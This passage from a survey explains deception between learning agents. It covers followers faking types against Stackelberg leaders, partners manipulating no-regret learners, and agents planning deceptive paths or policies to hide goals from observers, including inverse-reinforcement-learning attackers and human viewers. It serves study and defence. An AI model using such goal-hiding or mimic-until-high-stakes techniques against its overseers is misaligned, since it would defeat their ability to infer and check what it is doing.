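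The defender can respond with a *menu*, which specifies a strategy for each type the follower might appear to be. Here the defender keeps the two patrol strategies, but patrols the first area just over half the time against an apparent type B. A real B then prefers to attack the second area. A type A poacher that imitates B has to attack there too, for a payoff of −1/3, so it does better by acting as type A. The change lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.005 whenever it meets a real type B.

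| Situation | Type A's payoff | Defender against A | Defender against B | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types act truthfully | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A imitates B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu | 0 | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |
| Menu, but A stops imitating when it attacks | 1 | 0 | −0.005 | −0.0025 |

The best single strategy for both types also averages 0, so the menu recovers almost everything the defender lost to deception. But the menu works only if an imitator has to keep behaving like the type it imitates. A poacher that imitates B while the defender is learning and then attacks the first area still earns 1 (last row). The mimic does the same thing when it copies a harmless habit until the high-stakes round. Gan and colleagues leave this case to future work, though they expect a suitable menu would still earn the leader at least as much as the best single strategy.

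The other drawback is that the best menu is hard to compute when there are many possible types. Assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than the optimum divided by the number of types. The problem is manageable with only a few types. It also becomes a linear programme if the leader may answer each apparent type with a lottery over strategies and follower responses, chosen so that no type gains by imitating another. This requirement can reduce the leader's payoff, but never below that of the best single strategy. In another poaching example, with three types, lotteries raise the defender's average payoff from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

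Whether a defence is worth using depends on the game. Gan and colleagues simulated games with random payoffs and found that even a leader who trusted a deceitful follower usually earned almost as much as it would have with a truthful one. Some pretences even helped the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to like mutual cooperation reassures the leader enough to cooperate, and both do better. The leader's losses grew with the number of possible types, and were clearest when some types' interests conflicted with the leader's more than others' did. Results from random payoffs are therefore weak evidence about settings such as security, where the follower has a strong reason to choose a pretence that harms the leader.

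### Inventing a type

If the leader has no list of plausible types, the follower can invent a type. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that the follower can use fake payoffs to make the leader settle on a given pair of leader strategy and follower response if and only if that pair gives the leader at least its safety value. The follower acts as though it would respond to other commitments in ways that hurt the leader, so the chosen outcome looks like the best the leader can get. It can't push the leader below its safety value, because the leader can guarantee that much by playing its maximin strategy.

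In the game of Up and Down, the row player can guarantee itself 2, its safety value, by playing Down. Against an honest column player, the row player's best commitment earns it 11/3 and gives the column player 2/3. When the row player chooses Up, Left gives the column player nothing, but suppose the column player responds as though Left gave it almost 2. It will then choose Right only if the row player commits to playing Up nearly all the time. The row player does so and earns about 3, while the column player earns almost 2, three times what it would have earned honestly. Both still do better than in the ordinary equilibrium.

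The leader can lose much more in other games. In an example from Birmpas and colleagues, an honest follower earns 0.1 and the leader earns 0.9. By pretending that one of its actions is always worth 1, the follower can raise its payoff to 1 and reduce the leader's to 0.

Finding the best pretence is computationally easy. For each possible response, the follower solves a linear programme that maximises its true payoff while giving the leader at least its safety value, and picks the best result. The follower must know the leader's payoffs to do this. Since the fake responses all come from one consistent set of payoffs, the leader can't expose them by checking for consistency. A reliable list of types limits what the follower can claim, but it helps only if it includes the real types.

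### When manipulation is limited

In these results, the follower can imitate another type for as long as it likes. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) instead limits how much the follower can manipulate the leader. Over $T$ rounds, the leader makes noisy observations of the follower's actions, uses them to estimate a number that describes the follower's type, and uses the estimate in a fixed rule for rewarding or penalising the follower. The follower can shift its actions away from its best immediate response to influence later estimates, but the expected sum of its squared shifts, multiplied by a constant, can't exceed $C_T$.

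The leader's regret is its extra cost compared with knowing the follower's type. In the worst case over types, the lowest regret that any learning rule can achieve grows in proportion to

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,T\}\}.$$

Without manipulation, the leader's regret grows only logarithmically, so its average per round tends to zero. If the manipulation budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the regret, and the average no longer tends to zero.

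The proof that no learning rule does better relies on imitation. Suppose a leader could accurately distinguish two similar types of follower, and one type would prefer to be mistaken for the other. A follower of that type could add a constant shift to its actions so that the leader saw exactly what the other type would have produced. The more accurately the leader learns the other type, the better the imitation works.

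A simple rule achieves this rate. The leader averages its past observations, corrects for the effect of its own earlier estimates, and keeps the result within the range of possible types. It doesn't need to know the follower's budget. This protection is limited to the learning rule. Güçlü and colleagues keep the form of the incentive rule fixed, so their limit doesn't rule out making imitation unprofitable by changing the incentives, as a menu does. Their limit also doesn't cover followers that exploit a learning rule without imitating any type.

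Manipulation can also reduce the leader's regret if the leader learns badly. In one example, the follower's type is either 1 or −1, and the leader uses only its latest observation, so its estimate averages about 46% of the true value. The follower wants the leader to overestimate its type by a factor of three. A small amount of manipulation raises the average estimate to about 48%, which happens to be closer to the truth. By the paper's formula, this lowers the leader's average regret by at most about 0.3%, but a budget of 0.01 per round raises it by about 6%. The leader could gain far more by averaging all its observations, which would bring its average regret close to zero against a follower that didn't manipulate.

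## Which learning rules can a patient partner manipulate?

A partner can also profit from an agent's learning rule without imitating any type, as the opponent did by cycling through paper, rock and scissors against fictitious play. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that, like fictitious play, respond only to how often the partner has played each action. In one of its games, a variant of matching pennies, the agent can guess whether the partner will show heads or tails, winning a point if it is right and losing one if it is wrong. It can also pass, in which case it earns a tiny amount and the partner loses nothing.

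Suppose the agent uses fictitious play and happens to guess heads in the first round, when it has no data. The partner alternates, starting with tails.

| Round | Heads so far | Tails so far | Agent's choice | Partner's move | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Heads | Tails | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Pass | Tails | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Tails | Heads | 1 |

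Rounds 3 and 4 then repeat. The agent guesses only when tails is one ahead, which is exactly when the partner plays heads, so the partner earns about half a point a round. The partner could not earn anything with a fixed strategy that the agent knew about, because the agent would pass against a fair coin and guess correctly more often than not against a clearly biased one.

### Two kinds of regret

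An agent can judge its play in hindsight by asking how much a simple change would have gained. *External regret* compares its total with that of the best single action, played in every round against the same partner moves. *Swap regret* allows a separate replacement for each action. For instance, the agent might ask what it would have gained by passing whenever it guessed tails, and leaving its other choices alone. If the agent played $s_t$ and the partner $a_t$ in round $t$, the two are

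$$R_{\text{ext}}=\max_{s}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(s,a_t)-u(s_t,a_t)\bigr],\qquad R_{\text{swap}}=\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(\phi(s_t),a_t)-u(s_t,a_t)\bigr],$$

where $\phi$ assigns a replacement to every action. Swap regret is at least as large as external regret, because $\phi$ may replace everything with the same action. A rule has *no regret* if its expected external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the partner does, so that the average per round tends to zero. A rule with *no swap regret* meets the same condition for swap regret.

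In the guessing game, the agent loses about half a point a round, which it could have avoided by always passing. Its external regret after $T$ rounds is therefore about $T/2$, so fictitious play is not a no-regret rule. Hartline (2026) explains in a review of the field, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, that no deterministic rule can be no-regret, because someone who can predict every choice can always make it the wrong one. Randomising solves this problem, as in exponential weights, also called Hedge, which McCracken and Bowling tested. This rule multiplies an action's weight by a constant factor for each point the action would have earned, and plays actions in proportion to their weights. With $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret per round is at most $2\sqrt{\ln k/T}$, or 0.021 for three actions and 10,000 rounds.

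In a zero-sum game, having no regret is enough to protect the agent against a partner that exploits the timing of its moves. A no-regret agent does about as well as the best fixed reply to the partner's overall mix of moves, and that reply earns at least the value of the game. The guessing game is zero-sum apart from the tiny payment for passing, so a partner that alternates would gain almost nothing in the long run against an agent using exponential weights.

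### Beating the Stackelberg value

Agents are harder to defend in mixed-motive games. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) first shows that a partner can get about its Stackelberg value from any no-regret agent that has no redundant actions. The partner repeats its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is the agent's only best reply. The agent can then choose other replies in only a vanishing share of rounds.

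The partner can do much better against many common rules. The table below adapts their example, with the partner's payoff listed first. It uses 0.1 in place of a number that they let shrink towards zero.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The partner would like to play Bottom while the agent plays Right. But if the partner commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the agent prefers Middle. If the partner plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the agent does. The partner's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

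Now suppose the agent plays whichever action would have earned the most so far, and the partner plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Partner | Agent | Partner's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

In the first phase, Left builds up a small lead and Middle falls 500 points behind Right. Left's lead is gone after 50 rounds of Bottom, but Middle takes all 500 to catch up. The partner uses that delay to earn 0.9 a round. Exponential weights switches more gradually but has the same weakness, as does any rule that rarely plays an action whose past total is well below the best. Deng and colleagues call such rules *mean-based* and prove that the partner's average approaches 1 a round against all of them.

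External regret doesn't capture the problem. The agent finished with 0, and its external regret is 0 because no single action played in every round would have done better. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have earned −450. But its swap regret is 450, because in each of the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it a point.

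### Why low swap regret caps the partner

An agent with no swap regret would escape this trap because it keeps a separate record for each action it plays. As Hartline explains, when the agent switches to Right, it starts a new record of how Right compares with the alternatives. The first few rounds of Bottom are enough to show that Middle is better.

For the general argument, we group the rounds by the agent's action. If the agent has almost no swap regret, then in the rounds when it played Right, for example, Right was almost a best response to the partner's mix of moves in those rounds. The partner therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to that mix and receiving Right in reply, which is at most its Stackelberg value. The same holds for the agent's other actions, so the partner's average over the match is also at most about its Stackelberg value.

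This makes the rule *non-manipulable*, meaning that in the long run a partner gains nothing by varying its play instead of committing to one mixed strategy. If the agent has only two actions, low external regret is enough. The only swap that external regret doesn't cover exchanges the two actions, and its gain is the sum of the gains from replacing each one alone.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves the converse. If a rule can accumulate swap regret $R$, there is a game in which a partner gets $R/2$ more than its Stackelberg value over the match. In this game, the partner's payoff is half of what the agent would gain from the swap it failed to make. A partner that commits to a fixed strategy can't gain anything, because a best-responding agent has no profitable swap left.

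Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed that an agent can get low swap regret by running one copy of a no-regret rule for each of its actions. Each copy produces a mixed strategy. The agent then finds a set of probabilities that gives each action the same chance whether the agent uses them to draw an action directly or to draw a copy and play its mixed strategy. The copy for Right learns from each round in proportion to the probability of Right, so it limits regret over the rounds in which the agent plays Right. A refined version guarantees an average swap regret of at most $2\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, that bound is 0.036, a modest increase over the 0.021 for ordinary regret given the extra protection.

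### How much deception can gain

Ahmadi and colleagues measure a learning rule's weakness in a given game by the *deception bonus*, the partner's gain from its best sequence of moves over its best fixed strategy:

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}w(s_t,a_t)\;-\;T\,V.$$

Here $w$ is the partner's payoff, $V$ is the partner's Stackelberg value, and $s_t$ is the agent's response to the moves before round $t$. In the guessing game the bonus is about $T/2$. The bonus is zero if one of the agent's actions is strictly best whatever the partner does, because no history will then change the agent's choice.

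The bonus can be arbitrarily large if payoffs can be. Suppose the partner in the guessing game has a third move, which wins $B$ points from the agent if the agent passes and nothing otherwise. After one tails and one heads, the agent passes and the partner wins $B$. A partner with a fixed strategy could hardly ever use this move, because the agent would stop passing if it expected the move with more than a tiny probability.

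Ahmadi and colleagues also computed the bonus against fictitious play in games with random payoffs, using 500 games for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games and stayed low in the others, and they conclude that deception tends to benefit the deceiver in competitive settings. But this result depends on the learner. Any no-regret rule would remove the long-run bonus in every zero-sum game, so much of the bonus they measured comes from fictitious play being predictable. For a learner using a mean-based rule that randomises, such as exponential weights, the remaining danger is in mixed-motive games.

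Finding the best deception can be hard. Even in zero-sum games, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff against fictitious play. In one example game, a partner with only five actions has to prepare for 12,900 rounds before it can earn anything. But this difficulty is weak protection for the agent. A partner with three actions can compute its exact best sequence in time that grows with the cube of the number of rounds. The partner also may not need the best sequence, as simple alternation shows.

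A partner can sometimes exploit an agent without knowing which learning rule it uses. Suppose the partner knows only that the agent uses one of a short list of rules, each based on counts of the last few moves. The partner can try a deceptive sequence designed for each rule and repeat the ones that work. Over a long match, this earns at least about half of the best possible payoff. The proof assumes that the partner's payoffs are never negative and that the partner has a move, worth nothing to either side, that it can use to clear the agent's memory between trials.

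### Slow convergence and high stakes

The cap on the partner's gain applies only in the long run, which may be very long. Hartline gives a game in which the partner earns 1 if it plays Up and the agent plays Left. If the partner plays Up and the agent plays Right, the agent earns a small amount, say 0.01. All other payoffs are 0. The partner's Stackelberg value is 0, because the agent prefers Right whenever there is any chance of Up. But if the partner always plays Up and the agent plays Left half the time, the partner earns 0.5 a round while the agent's regret is only 0.005 a round. For a rule designed for payoffs of up to 1, the bound above guarantees a regret that low only after about 220,000 rounds.

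The agent gives up only 0.005 points a round in this case, but uneven stakes are more dangerous. Regret bounds grow in proportion to the largest payoff in any round. If one round in 10,000 is worth a thousand times as much as the others, the bound of 0.036 becomes 36 a round, which guarantees nothing. Low swap regret therefore does not protect the agent against a mimic that behaves harmlessly until one high-stakes round, though in a zero-sum game a limit on the loss in each round still protects the agent.

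A non-manipulable rule also does not protect the agent from a partner who commits to a strategy. In the game of Up and Down, a row player who commits to its best mixture still limits a column player with no swap regret to a payoff of about 2/3 a round.

### Private information and sequences of moves

In many games the agent learns something privately before each move, such as how much it values the item on sale that day. Mansour and colleagues show that a partner can still earn more than its Stackelberg value in such games when the agent defends itself by running a separate no-swap-regret rule for each private signal.

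The argument for the cap relied on sorting the rounds by the agent's action. With private signals there is no single way to sort them, because the rounds in which the agent would bid high after one signal aren't the same as those in which it would bid high after another. By varying its play over time, the partner can in effect use different proportions of moves against different signals without seeing the signals, which no fixed strategy can do.

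The remedy is to judge the agent's complete plans, which specify an action for every signal. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) does this with *profile swap regret*, which is zero if the overall record of play can be split into parts where the partner uses one fixed strategy and the agent's complete plan is a best response to it. In each part, the partner earns a payoff it could get by committing to that strategy, so its average payoff can't exceed the Stackelberg value. The same approach covers games with several moves in sequence, where ordinary swap regret is again too weak.

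With three actions and ten signals there are 59,049 complete plans, and the running time of Mansour and colleagues' method grows with that number. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 paper found efficient rules for profile swap regret, and that low profile swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient.

### Several learners at once

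Collina and colleagues study a partner that faces several independent learners, as a marketplace owner faces sellers' pricing programs. They call the learners *jointly non-manipulable* if the partner gains nothing in the long run by varying its play against all of them together. Learners can fail this condition even if each one has no swap regret.

In their example, a partner picks 0 or 1 each round, and two agents each earn a point for matching it. The partner earns a point when the agents differ from each other. Both agents run the Blum–Mansour rule. If the partner alternates between 0 and 1, neither number ever gets more than one ahead, so both agents keep choosing almost evenly at random. They differ about half the time, which is the highest rate possible when both agents use the same probabilities. If the partner tosses a fair coin instead, one number will be ahead by chance for long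 stretches. Both agents then choose that number more often, so they agree more often and the partner earns less.

The gain is small. The proof guarantees a difference of only about 0.00001 a round, and a rough calculation for the fair coin gives about 0.015. The agents match the partner about half the time in either case. The example shows that a guarantee for each learner separately doesn't imply one for all of them together, but it doesn't show how much several learners could lose in practice.

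Jointly non-manipulable rules exist. In Collina and colleagues' construction, the learners track the gap between actual play and a set of outcomes in which they all best-respond to one another and to a fixed partner strategy. Each round, they compute a Nash equilibrium of the game with an imaginary partner who aims to widen that gap, and play their parts in it. After $T$ rounds the gap is at most $\sqrt{2/T}$, and each learner has no swap regret.

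Finding an equilibrium every round takes a lot of computation, and in general games this probably can't be avoided. Collina and colleagues show why with a game in which the partner's payoff is whatever either of two learners could gain by switching to another action. The learners can keep the partner from profiting only by playing close to a Nash equilibrium. An efficient rule that worked in every game would therefore find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This doesn't rule out efficient rules for small games or for particular kinds, such as auctions.

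The joint guarantee also depends on every learner following the scheme. If one abandons it, the others can notice that their payoffs no longer match their predictions and fall back on ordinary no-swap-regret rules, which preserve only their individual guarantees. Learners that shared a secret source of randomness could avoid the problem by acting as a single player, but competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

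### The learning rule as a commitment

If the partner knows the agent's rule and plans around it, choosing a rule is a commitment that makes the agent the leader. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) examines which rule an agent should commit to when it knows its own payoffs but has only a probability distribution over the partner's.

Suppose the column player in the game of Up and Down announces that it will play Right as long as the row player plays Up, and Left forever after the first Down. The row player earns 3 a round by always playing Up, and at most 2 a round once it has played Down. A patient row player therefore plays Up, and the column player earns 2 a round, three times what it gets with no swap regret. No rule with low external regret can match this, because such a rule lets the row player earn about 11/3 a round, and the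 column player gets at most 2/3 in any outcome that gives the row player that much.

However, if the row player plays Down once by mistake and then returns to Up, carrying out the threat leaves the column player with nothing for the rest of the match, instead of the 2 a round it would have earned by playing Right. The column player also has to know the row player's payoffs well enough to choose a threat that works, and the row player has to believe the threat.

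Arunachaleswaran and colleagues analyse a learning rule through its *menu*, the set of long-run patterns of play that a partner can bring about against it. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, and every no-regret rule's menu contains this shared menu. A no-regret agent can therefore offer the partner extra outcomes that suit both of them, and switch to a no-swap-regret rule if the partner deviates from the outcome it chose. The paper shows how to compute the best such no-regret rule efficiently, even with many possible partner types. Without the no-regret requirement, the paper's method is efficient only when the game or the number of types is small.

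Some popular rules have a flaw under the same framework. In certain games, an agent using exponential weights could switch to another rule that does at least as well against every possible partner and better against some. No-swap-regret rules don't have this flaw. So an agent that knows little about its partner has good reason to use a no-swap-regret rule, but one that reliably knows the partner's payoffs may do better with a threat.

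### Partners who react

External and swap regret both measure how much more an agent would have earned by acting differently if its partner's moves had stayed the same, but a partner who reacts would have moved differently. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Two players who use tit-for-tat, copying each other's previous move, cooperate throughout. Yet each player's external regret grows every round, because defecting would have earned more if the other had kept cooperating anyway. Two players with no external regret end up defecting.

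Their alternative, *repeated policy regret*, compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by following another strategy from the start, with the partner responding to the changed history. By this measure, two players using tit-for-tat have almost no regret.

An agent can't keep this regret low against every partner. The strategies it compares itself with must change slowly, and both they and the partner's strategy must have imperfect memory. A partner that never forgot could punish the agent's first move forever, leaving it no chance to learn from the mistake. The paper's algorithms assume that the influence of old moves fades exponentially, and one of them also requires the partner to change its strategy slowly. In a bound for a simplified version of the regret, the error term also grows with memory. Each additional round of memory multiplies it by the number of joint actions,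 which is four in the prisoner's dilemma.

In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but each can play safe alone, learners that minimised these forms of regret reached more cooperative outcomes. But learning how a partner reacts also means learning to give in to its threats. In the bargaining example, an agent that learned the partner's reactions perfectly would offer 6, because the partner accepts 6 and refuses 2. The agent would have no regret, even if the partner was only pretending to be stubborn.

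## How do agents hide their goals from an observer who infers them?

An agent can also predict a partner by inferring the partner's goal from its observed actions, which is called *goal recognition*. Researchers have mostly studied it with routes, where an observer tries to tell which of several possible destinations a traveller is heading for. The observer is the agent that builds a model, and the traveller is the partner who may want that model to be wrong.

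Early methods compared the traveller's actions with a library of known plans. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner did without the library by assuming that travellers prefer cheap routes, so a goal is likelier the less the observed path departs from the cheapest route to it. Write $d(x,y)$ for the cost of the cheapest route from $x$ to $y$. If the traveller started at $s$, has spent $k$ so far and is now at $n$, then going on to goal $g$ would involve a total detour of at least

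$$k+d(n,g)-d(s,g).$$

An observer with no initial reason to favour any goal should judge the goal with the smallest detour most likely. Since $k$ is the same for every goal, it does not affect the comparison. The recogniser in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) therefore needs only the traveller's starting point and current location.

Suppose a delivery robot on open ground may be heading for a bank or a station, which are 8 steps apart and each 10 steps from its start. After three steps straight towards the bank, the robot is seven steps from it, so it has made no detour if the bank is its goal. The station is now about 8.3 steps away, so the robot has made a detour of about 1.3 steps if the station is its goal. The observer should therefore favour the bank.

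### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina used this inference to plan paths that mislead the observer. They call a step *truthful* if the true goal looks more likely than every other goal, and *deceptive* otherwise. They took two ways to deceive from the military strategists Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley. *Dissimulation* hides the true goal among others, and *simulation* suggests a false one. If the robot is bound for the bank, it can dissimulate by walking towards the point midway between the bank and the station, which keeps it equally far from both. It can simulate by walking to the station first.

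Both tricks stop working at the same distance from the bank. Let $a$ be the distance from the start to the true goal, $b$ the distance from the start to the decoy, and $c$ the distance between the two. On the cheapest route between the goals, a position $\beta$ away from the true goal is $c-\beta$ away from the decoy. The two goals look equally likely there if

$$\beta-a=(c-\beta)-b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta=\frac{c+a-b}{2}.$$

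No position closer to the true goal than $\beta$ can be deceptive, on any route. A position at distance $x$ from the true goal is at least $c-x$ from the decoy (assuming that routes are equally long in both directions). The decoy can look as likely as the true goal only if $x-a\ge(c-x)-b$, which means $x\ge\beta$. Every path therefore has a *last deceptive point*, at least $\beta$ from the true goal, after which all its steps are truthful. With several decoys, the smallest $\beta$ sets the limit.

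For the robot, $a$ and $b$ are 10 and $c$ is 8, so the last deceptive point is at best 4 steps from the bank. A decoy beyond the true goal works better, because moving towards the goal also brings the robot closer to the decoy. If the station were 14 steps from the start and still 8 from the bank, the robot could hide its goal until it was 2 steps from the bank. If the station were directly behind the bank, the robot could take the shortest path and hide its goal until it stopped at the bank.

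### Measures of deception and what it costs

Masters and Sardina measure deception in three ways. *Magnitude* applies to a single step. For simulation, it is the probability of the most likely false goal minus that of the true one. For dissimulation, it is the entropy of the observer's beliefs, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all goals look equally likely. *Density* is one divided by the number of truthful steps on the path. *Extent* is how much of the necessary journey the traveller has completed at the last deceptive point, calculated as the distance from start to goal, $d(s,g)$, minus the distance still to go. The robot can complete at most 6 of its 10 steps by that point. Counting deceptive steps instead would be a poor measure, because a robot could keep circling the station without getting nearer to the bank.

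The experiment compared five strategies on 50 route-finding problems set on video game maps, each with three candidate goals besides the true one. The last three columns of the table show how often the true goal was still hidden after 10%, 50% and 99% of the part of the route where deception was possible.

| Strategy | Average path cost | Hidden at 10% | Hidden at 50% | Hidden at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
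| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| Visit the decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cheapest path through the last deceptive point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, favouring the decoy where routes fork | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| The same, avoiding all truthful positions | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Visiting the decoy made the journey 74% longer, while the last strategy hid the goal for just as long and made the journey 15% longer. That strategy's path took about a thousand times as long to compute as the decoy path, though computing a map of probabilities in advance would remove most of that difference. Even on the shortest path, the goal was still hidden halfway along the stretch in 40% of cases, so an observer can misread a traveller who isn't trying to deceive anyone.

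These results hold only if the observer expects short routes, doesn't expect deception, and judges by the traveller's current position alone. Suppose the robot visits the station and then walks three steps towards the bank. It has taken 13 steps, so its detour is 6 steps if the station is the goal and 8 if the bank is. The recogniser still ranks the station as the likelier goal, although the robot has just left it. Masters and Sardina point out that a human would see at once that a traveller who doesn't stop at the decoy isn't going there. They expect the ambiguous route to fool people for longer.

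An observer who controls the environment can also alter its layout, for instance by closing a route that leads to several goals, to shorten the distance an agent can travel before its goal is clear. Sarah Keren and colleagues call this *goal recognition design*. Masters and Sardina note that it can also help a deceptive agent, because when routes to different goals separate sooner, the agent can start heading clearly towards a false goal sooner.

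The same ideas apply beyond routes. Price, Pereira and colleagues, in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, developed methods and measures for planning problems in general.

### Hiding and faking rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions bring the most reward, and its reward function serves as its goal. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, replaced route costs with learned estimates of the future reward from each action, training one set of estimates for each reward function the observer might consider. The observer adds up how much reward the agent's actions wasted under each function, and a function's probability falls exponentially with that total. If every step has a reward of −1, a path that wastes two steps if the goal is the bank and none if it is the station makes the station $e^2$, or about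 7.4, times as likely as the bank.

Their *ambiguity model* considers only actions that make progress towards the true goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain about the goal. It ignores false goals that have become implausible, because trying to keep every false goal plausible makes the agent zigzag. Their *irrationality model* gives some weight to actions that make no sense for any of the goals.

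The researchers scored each path, on maps and in the game Pac-Man, by the average magnitude of its simulation. Honest agents scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16, and the irrationality model −0.13 at its milder setting and −0.009 at its stronger one. Because all the scores are negative, even the deceptive agents made the true goal look likelier than any false one, averaged over the path. The strongly irrational agent's paths were sometimes more than four times as long as the honest ones. As in Masters and Sardina's tests, the algorithm that evaluated the paths assumed the agents were not trying to deceive it.

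Neither model requires knowing exactly how the observer reasons, but both require a list of the reward functions it might consider. An observer using *inverse reinforcement learning* works without such a list, searching for the reward function that best explains a record of behaviour. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, studied how to mislead this kind of observer in a simulated computer network. An attacker watches five machines, some real and some decoys. It infers their rewards and attacks the one that seems most important.

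Kim and colleagues' defender balances reward against deception. Let $x(s,a)$ be how often the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ (counting later steps for less), and let $x^*$ be the same quantity for the best honest behaviour. In *diversionary* deception, which aims for any false conclusion, the defender maximises

$$\sum_{s,a}\Bigl[r(s,a)\,x(s,a)+\beta\,\bigl(x(s,a)-x^*(s,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

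where $r$ is the true reward and $\beta$ is now the weight on deception. In *targeted* deception, the defender instead pays a penalty for straying from behaviour that fits a chosen false goal. In *equivocal* deception, it pays a penalty if it spends more time in the real goal states than in the decoy ones, or less. The weights aren't comparable, because they multiply different quantities. The table gives results for a network with one real machine, against an attacker that uses a neural network for its inference.

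| Deception | Weight β | Attacks on the real machine in 100 runs | Share of best reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99–100 | 100% |
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | 98.04% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | 99.95% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 | 99.99% |

With targeted deception, the attacker chose the intended decoy in all 100 runs. The same weights also misled two simpler inference algorithms. A heavier weight didn't always hide the real machine better. In the diversionary case, the attacker always found it at a weight of 0.3, never at 0.4, and 42 times out of 100 at 0.9.

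Kim and colleagues proved a limit on the lost reward that grows in proportion to the weight $\beta$. The limit is very cautious. For diversionary deception in a network with two real machines, it allows a loss of about 33% at a weight of 0.4, but the actual loss was under 1%. A designer relying on the limit to guarantee at least 80% of the best reward would have to keep the weight below about 0.24. At 0.2, the attacker still found a real machine in a third of the runs.

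Deception probably reduced reward so little here because decoys carried out much of the misleading behaviour. Their rewards were 1% of a real machine's, so making them behave oddly sacrificed almost no reward, whereas a traveller without decoys has to take the detour itself. The attacker also assumed that the behaviour it saw was sincere, and Kim and colleagues leave attackers who expect deception to future work.

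### Are people fooled?

*Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) tested deceptive paths on people. Its planner uses a model of the observer with a setting for how efficient the observer expects the traveller to be. If the observer expects near-perfect efficiency, the traveller only has to avoid places that a shortest path to its goal might cross. If the observer expects less, the traveller has to go closer to the decoy to mislead the observer. If the observer expects almost random movement, it learns nothing from any path, so it can't be misled and the planner chooses the shortest path.

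In the first study, 320 people each saw part of one path across a small grid with obstacles and two possible goals. They guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The researchers compared their planner's path with the shortest path, a path that visited the decoy goal first, and a path from a method that Anca Dragan, Rachel Holladay and Siddhartha Srinivasa had designed for robots, which starts from the shortest path and improves it by small adjustments. People guessed wrong ten times as often with the new planner's path as with the shortest one, and twice as often as with the robot method's. Visiting the decoy first also worked well. That path and the new planner's both produced wrong guesses until about halfway, while the robot method's path revealed the goal after a quarter of the journey.

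The second study had 240 participants and four possible goals. The decoy nearest to the true goal lay on the shortest path, so visiting it first meant taking the same route as a robot with nothing to hide. This rule fooled far fewer people than the new planner did. The robot method did about as well as the planner on people's first guesses, but when people also named a second choice, both guesses were wrong more often with the planner. Each person saw only one path, so neither study shows what people would do after discovering that a robot had misled them.

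Liu and colleagues told 69 people that the agent might be hiding its destination, then showed each person 38 partial paths. After seeing a quarter of a path, people did little better than chance. They were less accurate than the recognition algorithm, even about honest agents, for which they tended to favour a false destination early on. Liu and colleagues suggest that people suspected a feint. A warning can therefore make an observer worse at reading honest partners. Deceptive agents misled people more when there were five possible goals than when there were three. Participants received $4 however well they guessed, so they had little reason to try hard.

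People also think of these tricks themselves. Masters and Sardina cite an experiment in which people drew a route as though someone were watching them. The researchers who ran it counted 38 recognisable strategies, including heading straight for a decoy.

Savas and colleagues' planner has to know how the observer measures a route's efficiency and how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. It also needs spare time to deceive the observer. In a simulation on the streets of Manhattan with real travel-time data, the planner had to reach its goal within a set time with at least 80% probability. It pretended to head for the decoy when it had 40 minutes, but took the shortest path when it had 30.

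### Observers who act on what they see

The path studies mostly measure what the observer believes, but a traveller often cares more about what the observer does. Suppose a thief wants to meet the robot at its destination and must set off for one of the two buildings five steps before the robot arrives. At first, the thief thinks the robot is equally likely to be heading for either building, and the robot uses the same kind of route whichever building is its goal.

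| Robot's route | Thief who takes the path at face value is right | Thief who knows the robot's rule is right |
|---|---|---|
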